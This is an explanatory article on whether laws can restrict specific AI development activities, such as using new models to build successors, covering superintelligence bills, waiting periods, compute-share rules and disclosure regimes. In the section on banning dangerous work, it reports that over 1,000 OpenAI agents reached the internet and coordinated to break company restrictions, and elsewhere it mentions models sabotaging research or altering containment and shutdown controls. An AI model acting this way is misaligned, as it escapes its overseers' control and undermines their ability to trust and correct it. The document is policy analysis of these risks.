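# Restricting specific AI development activities by law, and whether such rules can be enforced without disclosure

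## What it means to restrict an activity instead of a company or a model

An activity-based restriction is a rule that forbids or limits a defined kind of work, whoever does it. Speed limits and closed fishing seasons are examples. In AI policy, the work is usually some part of making AI, such as using a newly trained model to help build its successor. Interest in such rules grew in 2026, as the companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers) handed much of their research over to those models. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Proposals from the same year range from bills that would ban some of this work to waiting periods that would keep a new model out of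 capability research for a set time. Critics of both would rather regulate the company as a whole.

### What a rule can attach to

Every regulation needs some fact that brings a person, a firm or a product under it. For AI there are four common ones.

A rule can apply to a company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) includes a sample clause that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company is covered, the law can regulate its conduct generally, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

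A rule can also apply to a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train. Its successor, SB 53, uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model".

An activity rule applies only while certain work is under way. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider requiring developers to run certain automated research systems only in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection.

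A fourth kind of rule applies to the use of a finished system, or to the outcome of that use. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems make decisions that materially affect a consumer's access to things like banking, insurance or a job. Use and activity overlap, since a developer that has its own model do research is using it. The main difference is that use rules concern what people do with AI products, while the activity rules discussed here concern how companies make them.

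Real statutes combine restrictions on companies, models and activities. Even the billion-dollar clause has to define an activity, because someone must decide which spending counts as AI research. A rough definition is enough there, since the largest developers spend more than a billion dollars under any sensible definition. A ban on an activity needs a more precise one, because every doubtful case is a possible violation.

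Finance is the usual precedent for company-level rules. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, with duties that vary by features such as size. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They contrast this with medicines, where the rules apply to each drug because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through something its maker does later. On their account, company-level rules belong where risk depends continuously on how the whole firm behaves. Finance also has activity rules. Institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and the Volcker Rule, which Congress passed in 2010, stops banks from trading for their own profit. The Volcker Rule is a hybrid, since it bans an activity but binds only one class of company.

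### Three kinds of prohibition and how each gets enforced

The target of a prohibition determines what enforcement requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI bans into three types. A capability prohibition targets what a system can do, however anyone uses it, so enforcement implies testing the system in advance. A use prohibition targets a particular application, whatever the system is capable of, so enforcement implies policing conduct. An outcome prohibition targets a harmful result, regardless of design or intent, so enforcement depends on incident reports and liability, which both come after the harm.

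A ban on using AI to build AI is a use prohibition under this scheme, so someone has to watch what developers do. That is harder than monitoring most other banned uses. A tenant screened by a landlord with a forbidden system may complain, but when a model rewrites the training code for its successor, only people who work for the developer see it.

Legislatures have had more practice banning conduct than banning capabilities. In the laws, guidance and strategies that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions on what an actor does with a system outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. Their sample leaves out the United States and China, and none of its twenty jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer. It therefore shows how governments write AI bans in general, but provides little evidence of how a government would write one for a frontier developer within its borders.

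### The parts of a restriction

A hypothetical rule might bar a developer, for some months after training a model, from using it to improve the capabilities of later models. To work as law, this rule would need at least six parts.

The rule needs to define "use" and "improve". Writing training code presumably counts, but it is less clear whether checking a colleague's code for bugs does.

A rule that restricts an activity needs a threshold so that it doesn't cover a student fine-tuning a small model. But thresholds encourage evasion. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, cite the $10,000 reporting threshold in finance, which led many people and businesses to split large transactions into smaller ones.

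A rule that restricts an activity needs exemptions, and safety research is the obvious candidate. But much work advances both safety and capability. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. It classified work as capability research if it advanced both equally, which it called the conservative choice. If a rule exempted safety research, a developer would have a strong incentive to count that work as safety research instead.

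A rule that restricts an activity needs an authority that can update its criteria. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from newer training methods and from using extra computing time before it answers. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have escaped the bill's threshold. Lawmakers had debated that threshold for months, and it was already a poor guide to which models mattered. Toner and Fist likewise thought that any regulator would need the power to revise its criteria regularly.

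The rule also needs a way to find violations, which drafters can forget to include. Schwab and colleagues deliberately recorded bans that don't mention detection, classifying them as prohibitions without enforcement machinery. The rule needs a sanction as well. SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general seek damages for critical harms, but that is of little help against work that is dangerous mainly for what it may lead to. Chan and colleagues propose that governments develop options to pause particular research workloads in data centers.

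A temporary restriction must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of the company's own research, lists these as requirements for a credible pause.

### How frontier research runs, and how much of it AI does

Training a large model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text representing nearly the entire internet. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how the model uses what it learned. The most important of these is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the answer, and learns from which attempts succeed. Pretraining once took about 99% of the computing power, or compute, that went into a model. By mid-2025, industry observers put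 the post-training share at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to rise.

Around the big training runs, which can last three months or more, researchers conduct experiments to learn which changes to the data, algorithms or code will improve the next model. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). The mix matters for a regulator because a frontier training run is a single large event, while the experiments and code changes behind it are small, constant and spread through the company.

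AI agents now do much of this smaller work. They write, run and test code, and delegate parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude is also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

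The share of AI-led work is lower on broader measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic built from its internal work records. The index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from about 1% in March, and at AL3 or above on more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

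Other developers give less detail. OpenAI has said that AI assists practically all parts of the company, and Google has said that it assists almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, though to varying degrees.

It is harder to measure how much this speeds up progress. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the second half of 2026. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people were still in charge of the research. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive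 as they would be without AI, but developers tend to overestimate such gains.

### Recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. People apply the term to different points on a range that runs from a chatbot suggesting a few lines of code, through agents that work alone for hours, to models that train their successors with nobody involved. In its essay, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". About three months later, Amodei applied it to a process that was already starting across the industry. The choice of meaning matters legally because a ban on the loose version would have stopped most of the work that Anthropic measured in August 2026, while a ban on the fully autonomous version would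 have stopped none of it.

The proposals respond to a worry about a feedback loop, in which better AI acts as a larger and faster research workforce and so produces still better AI. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which economists capture in a number called r, the returns to research effort. If AI did all of the research, progress would fade with r below 1, hold its pace at exactly 1, and accelerate above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain, because the data are thin and shortages of compute, tasks that are hard to automate, or the length of training runs could all slow the loop.

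### Four things "disclosure" can mean

The companies hold the information needed to judge any of this, and they use their newest models internally first. Disclosure means any duty to share that information outside the company, and it takes several forms.

The most familiar form of disclosure is publication. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a voluntary example, with figures on AI-led research, oversight of agents and the division of compute. A second form is a confidential report to a regulator. Toner and Fist discuss a registry of large models, an idea they credit to a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Developers could report training compute, test results and security practices to the regulator, which would decide what, if anything, to make public. A third form only requires the company to keep records that an inspector can demand,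 much as taxpayers keep receipts. Developers already hold material of this kind. For example, Anthropic's online monitor screens every action its agents take on the main platform, which came to more than a billion decisions in August 2026.

The fourth form is access for outside evaluators. Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with roughly the same access as employees. He cites the example of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. A company can grant this access and still keep a good deal secret. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive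 and might show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In the same exercise, METR had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and found that the public version understated the acceleration under way. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

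"Without disclosure" can therefore describe very different regimes. A regulator may still be fully informed when nothing is published. If the company doesn't have to file reports, an inspector can still visit and check, provided the company has kept records. If there are no records or evaluators either, enforcement has to rely on what outsiders can observe and what insiders choose to reveal.

### The question and the three disputes

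People disagree on three points that determine whether a law can restrict specific AI development activities, and whether a government can enforce that law if companies have little or no duty to disclose.

One question is whether a statute can separate the forbidden work from safety research and ordinary software engineering when the same agents do all of it. Another is whether the rules can keep pace with AI progress. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less, to outpace normal policymaking, so the rules would have to exist beforehand and somebody would have to keep them current. The last is whether outsiders could detect violations. Anthropic itself considers secret AI development much harder to detect than violations of earlier arms control agreements, since a training run is far easier to conceal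 than a missile silo, and using a finished model to write the next one's code may leave even less for an outsider to see.

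## The case for banning the most dangerous work outright

Supporters of a ban start from the size of the harm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make the fullest case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. They point out that governments already take strict precautions in areas such as the nuclear industry against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

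The MIRI drafters concede that a ban is usually not the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align it with human values. A licensing system needs an inspector who can tell a safe design from an unsafe one, and without such an inspector, a license only gives official permission to take the risk.

Supporters of a ban also want governments to act before a dangerous model exists. Until then, governments only need to control training. Afterwards, they would also have to control what people do with the finished model, which calls for more invasive monitoring.

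A ban also has the advantage of binding every developer equally. Scher and colleagues describe the leading companies as facing a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone expects the others to carry on. A rule against the work itself removes that worry within the country that adopts it, and also covers newcomers too small for an entity-based rule. It does not stop developers abroad. The drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The prohibition bills proposed in 2026, two American and one British, would all have their governments seek international agreements.

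Supporters also distrust the companies' promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors of one American bill list commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt, pause or delay work if their models outgrew their safeguards, and write that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. They also say that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet, exchanged messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. A rule that depends on how careful a company is requires somebody to judge the company's sincerity and competence, whereas a flat ban requires them only to establish whether the forbidden work took place.

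According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

A prohibition only partly removes the need to rely on a company's good faith. The regulator no longer has to judge whether managers mean well, but someone still has to establish what the company did, and most of the evidence is inside the company, whose word the sponsors don't trust.

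Republican leaders opposed binding rules of any kind. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as arguing that Congress is less qualified than the developers to understand the technology. That objection is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a short prohibition, provided the prohibition is drafted clearly enough to apply without technical judgment.

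### Three bills that define superintelligence

Senators had written a definition of superintelligence a year before anyone in Congress introduced a ban on it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Its definition has three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

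- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

A system also counts if somebody could easily modify it to meet all three.

S. 2938 uses the definition to tell the Department of Energy what to look for in a testing program, but doesn't forbid such a system. The department would then propose options for Congress, up to nationalization. The bill does contain a narrower ban. No one may deploy a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train unless its developer takes part in the program and hands over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) when the energy secretary asks. A violation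 costs at least $1 million a day.

"Deploy" here means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep a model for its own research without triggering the ban. The duty to take part can begin earlier, when a developer takes steps to start a training run, but the secretary has to know what to ask for. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls this a gap because, without a disclosure requirement, the government can't confidently know what capabilities companies are creating before they deploy them publicly. The bill is also slow to update, since the secretary may propose a new definition of the covered models, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

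Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced on September 23. Their definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, borrowed phrases from S. 2938 but dropped the requirement that a system meet several conditions at once. Matching human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" would have been enough to qualify. Under that wording, a prosecutor could have made a serious argument that some 2026 models were already illegal.

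The introduced bill is narrower. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web that the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of the second condition. Both conditions describe a system's capabilities rather than a kind of work.

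Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on any system that takes 10^25 or more operations to train. This is a model-based rule, with a threshold one-tenth of the one in S. 2938. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so a government slow to staff the department could prolong it for years. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

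The sponsors say the bill also deals with AI that builds AI, but accounts conflict on how it does so. Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. Stan, going by the bill's section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, which would lead to closer scrutiny rather than make the model illegal. Under either version, the test is whether a model can change its own functions, so a model that only writes training code for a successor might not meet it.

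The new department would decide much of the detail, with advice from a board of scientists. Developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before public deployment, and the department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". So the bill relies heavily on disclosure to the government, even though its headline provision is a simple ban.

The bill's exemptions depend mostly on scale. Casar said that it would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but neither the early summary nor the press release mentions an exemption for safety research on large models. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban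 Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve. Both penalties would also apply to attempts to violate or get around the rules.

The British bill defines the systems it bans by their power over the state, not by comparison with human intelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill shortly before the American one. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the ban covers systems that can seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This definition avoids disputes over what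 counts as a cognitive task, but a court would have to predict the outcome of a contest between the system and the authorities.

Sobel's bill would also monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence, and create criminal offenses with large fines or imprisonment. Developers would reach those precursors before superintelligence itself, so the decision about what counts as a precursor would affect them more than the bill's main definition. Monitoring would require developers to report to somebody or let inspectors in. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine, but treated superintelligence as different in kind. The bill is unlikely to pass because private members' bills rarely become law.

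### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, proposed something closer to an activity-based restriction, the Human Control Over AI Act. At the end of September 2026, he had not yet introduced it, and it was still a plan and a summary he had shared with the broadcaster CNBC. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the act would ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that alter their basic goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would work like a licensing requirement, prohibiting each activity until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it.

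The ban's scope depends on the meaning of "recursively self-improve". According to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna explained it on television as "AI that can train itself", without human beings doing the training, and added that developers did not yet have this capability. On that reading, the ban is preventive, and a company might stay within the law by having one employee approve whatever the agents propose.

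The rest of the plan is harder to evade. Every frontier developer would have to host independent auditors who answer directly to the agency. The agency would also write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and regulate developers' advanced chips. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorized system. These offenses are easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence because a person who switches off a log knows at the time that they are doing so. The ban on disabling logging also protects the records that would reveal other violations.

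Khanna's plan shows that a ban on an activity tends to bring a large regulatory apparatus with it. The plan's agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so in practice the plan would regulate specific companies, with the ban as one part of that regulation. Khanna also supports the Sanders–Casar bill and has said that it would specifically target self-improving AI. The published summaries of the bill don't support a claim that strong.

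### The research article in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a true activity rule, since it forbids certain kinds of research regardless of what systems they produce. Its other main limit is on compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The agreement needs the research ban because compute limits weaken as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

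The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft would allow people to keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By the drafters' figures, 16 such chips need two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22, so people could then train the model quickly without being monitored. A single discovery can also reduce the required compute faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

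Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". It lists four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required;
- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds;
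- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chipmaking is on the list because new manufacturing methods could produce chips that nobody tracks. Monitoring is feasible largely because chipmaking is now complex and centralized. Chip design is on the list because efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data center easier to hide.

The draft allows and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Safety research has no exemption of its own and is allowed only if it falls outside the definition of restricted research. A safety technique that also made general-purpose models much more capable would therefore be restricted, whereas most exemptions for safety work would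 allow it.

Restricted research falls into two classes. Controlled research may go ahead, but the national government must monitor it and make it available for review by an international body, the Research Controls division. Prohibited research may not take place, and governments must not assist it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The division decides which work belongs in which class under Article VIII.

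The division, in which every member country has a representative, could interpret the categories and answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie. It could also change the definition of restricted research and the line between controlled and prohibited work, following the draft's amendment procedure. The drafters compare its role to that of the agency that makes everyday decisions about nuclear secrets in the United States. Definitions could change much faster than under S. 2938, where any new definition has to pass through Congress. But the rules would lose some of the clarity that makes a prohibition attractive, because a researcher couldn't learn from the text alone what is forbidden.

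A ban on publishing and teaching also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even when private citizens produce it. The courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. They came close in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be a harder case than bomb design because the knowledge is already widespread in the private sector, as the drafters acknowledge.

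One of the draft's assumptions is out of date. According to the draft, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough, as of August 2025, for their work to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on whether anyone was training a new model, which is much easier to check than what an existing model is working on. A year later, Claude was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development from high-level prompts. Article VIII would still forbid a company to have a model search for better training methods, because it restricts the research regardless of who or what does it. But the verification plan would now need controls on running existing models. The drafters had hoped to avoid such controls, but had warned that delay would make them necessary.

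### Breaking the law without knowing it

One objection to the bills that ban superintelligence is that they prohibit a capability rather than an activity, and a developer who starts a training run doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The developer may learn from tests weeks afterward that the model meets the definition, when the forbidden development has already happened. The Sanders–Casar bill seems to allow for this, since it has the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A prosecutor who sought a 20-year sentence would probably have to argue about what the developer knew or should have foreseen, which would bring back the inquiry into good faith that a flat ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

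Scher and colleagues share this objection's premise that AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, but they conclude that governments should set conservative limits that stop development well short of the danger. Developers can estimate how many operations a training run will take, so they can know before starting whether it is legal. The Sanders–Casar pause at 10^25 operations and the requirement to submit plans before development serve the same purpose.

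This is a good answer for large training runs, but it gives up precision. The drafters' limit of 10^24 operations is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that people have used widely without catastrophe. They defend the margin by arguing that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction well below 10% will find that argument much less persuasive.

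The answer works less well for research. A researcher usually finds out whether a new training method "dramatically" reduces the compute required by trying it, so the rule on research has the same defect as the ban on a capability, on a smaller scale. The MIRI draft offers two remedies: researchers can ask the Research Controls division about doubtful work beforehand, and each country must set up a secure channel for reporting and containing restricted discoveries made by accident. But Article IX, which creates the channel, also requires penalties for restricted research and promises no immunity to those who come forward. A researcher who accidentally discovered a forbidden improvement would have a duty to report it but might well say nothing because of the risk of prosecution.

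## The case for limits that can be counted: waiting periods and compute shares

Several proposals from 2026 would slow AI research by limiting something that an inspector can count, because a researcher may not know whether an idea will bring superintelligence closer. A company does know when it finished training a model and how many of its chips are serving customers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. Since recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, a rule must draw a line between routine coding help and a model that builds its successor alone. Amodei proposes using a period of time to draw that line, in a passage that the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how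 much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

Until recently, limits usually counted the operations in a training run, but that count has become a poor guide to capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models. Newer designs measure days of waiting, shares of a company's compute, or how well a model predicts text.

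Few of these limits are ready to become law. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to choose a flawed version unless someone works out the mechanisms first.

### Waiting periods

Under Amodei's proposed law, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Revistaeyn.com's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* reports that the law would allow narrow exceptions for safety work. During the wait, the company could continue its research with older models, and the waiting period alone would not stop it from selling the new one.

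The power to extend the period may matter more than its initial length. An agency could respond to a jump in capabilities by lengthening the wait without going back to Congress, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve a new definition of the models it covers. But Amodei's clause sets no maximum, so an agency could also extend the delay until it was close to a ban.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so once the company has judged the model safe for internal use, its researchers can spend the two weeks testing it and studying whether it behaves as they intend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei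 said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

Anthropic's 14-day period starts when training ends, but that date can be unclear because post-training has several stages and companies often go on updating a model after they release it. A partly trained version may already write good code, and a pledge about the 14 days after training does not clearly cover it. A statute would have to specify which event starts the period and whether a later update restarts it. It would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a developer could make many small improvements and argue that none of them was significant.

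Häggström considers 14 days far too short. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. The six waits would then add up to 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and assuming no progress is also generous, since research with older models would continue. He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt that period unless competitors do the same.

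### Letting only older models do AI research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a stricter rule in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under this rule, an AI could conduct or assist AI research and development only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group published its proposals about a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers called for tools to pace automated AI development.

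An inspector would need to know when each model finished training and whether the company had used it for AI research. Nobody would have to decide whether a new model was significantly more capable than the last, because the rule applies to every model. It also covers AI research in general, whereas Amodei's clause covers only work that enhances capabilities. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

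In December 2026, a nine-month rule would allow only models that finished training by early March. At Anthropic, this would move research back towards its state in March 2026, when Claude completed about 1% of the work from high-level prompts, compared with 26% in August. It would not go all the way back, because the company now has better tools around its models and more practice using them. The restriction would also loosen over time, as researchers could start using a model from August 2026 in May 2027.

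The rule would slow the feedback loop most when progress is rapid, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the frontier. The group hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid, since on their view it would be a small burden. The rule would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Developers would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give society more warning of what was coming.

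The length of the lag is debatable. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay on the same group's blog, suggests six months as a stopgap. He also suggests barring any model made after January 2026 from AI research, a fixed cutoff under which the permitted models would never improve.

### How much delay the waits would buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. He looked at two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research and development, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

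| Waiting period | Assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | Stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second milestone is delayed more than the first because waits accumulate over successive models. Even so, 14-day waits add up to only about four weeks, a third of what Häggström allowed for, though he was considering a different endpoint.

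Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues in the meantime, and the training run can benefit from what it finds. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called the postponement substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A delay can therefore hurt a company's competitive position and still have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

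These figures are medians of wide distributions, and all come from the model of one group, which wants longer delays than Amodei proposes. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the 60-to-90-day wait would apply to every incremental improvement, since Amodei's clause covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A law with that wording would probably achieve less than the table suggests.

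### Compute shares

The AI Futures Project also proposes a compute allocation rule. A frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. The percentages are examples, and a government could adjust them as it learned how they affected progress.

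Suppose a company has a million AI chips and uses half of them to develop new models. Under the rule, at least 700,000 chips would serve customers and 250,000 would do published safety research. That leaves 50,000, a 90% cut, for all work on capabilities, including training runs, experiments and the agents that write the code. A training run that used to occupy 300,000 chips for three months would take 18 months on 50,000, and the company would have no chips left for other capabilities research while it ran.

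The actual cut would be smaller, because safety research sometimes makes models more capable too. In its modeling, the group assumes this spillover is worth another 5% of the company's compute. The hypothetical company would then have the equivalent of 100,000 chips for capabilities, and the cut would be 80%.

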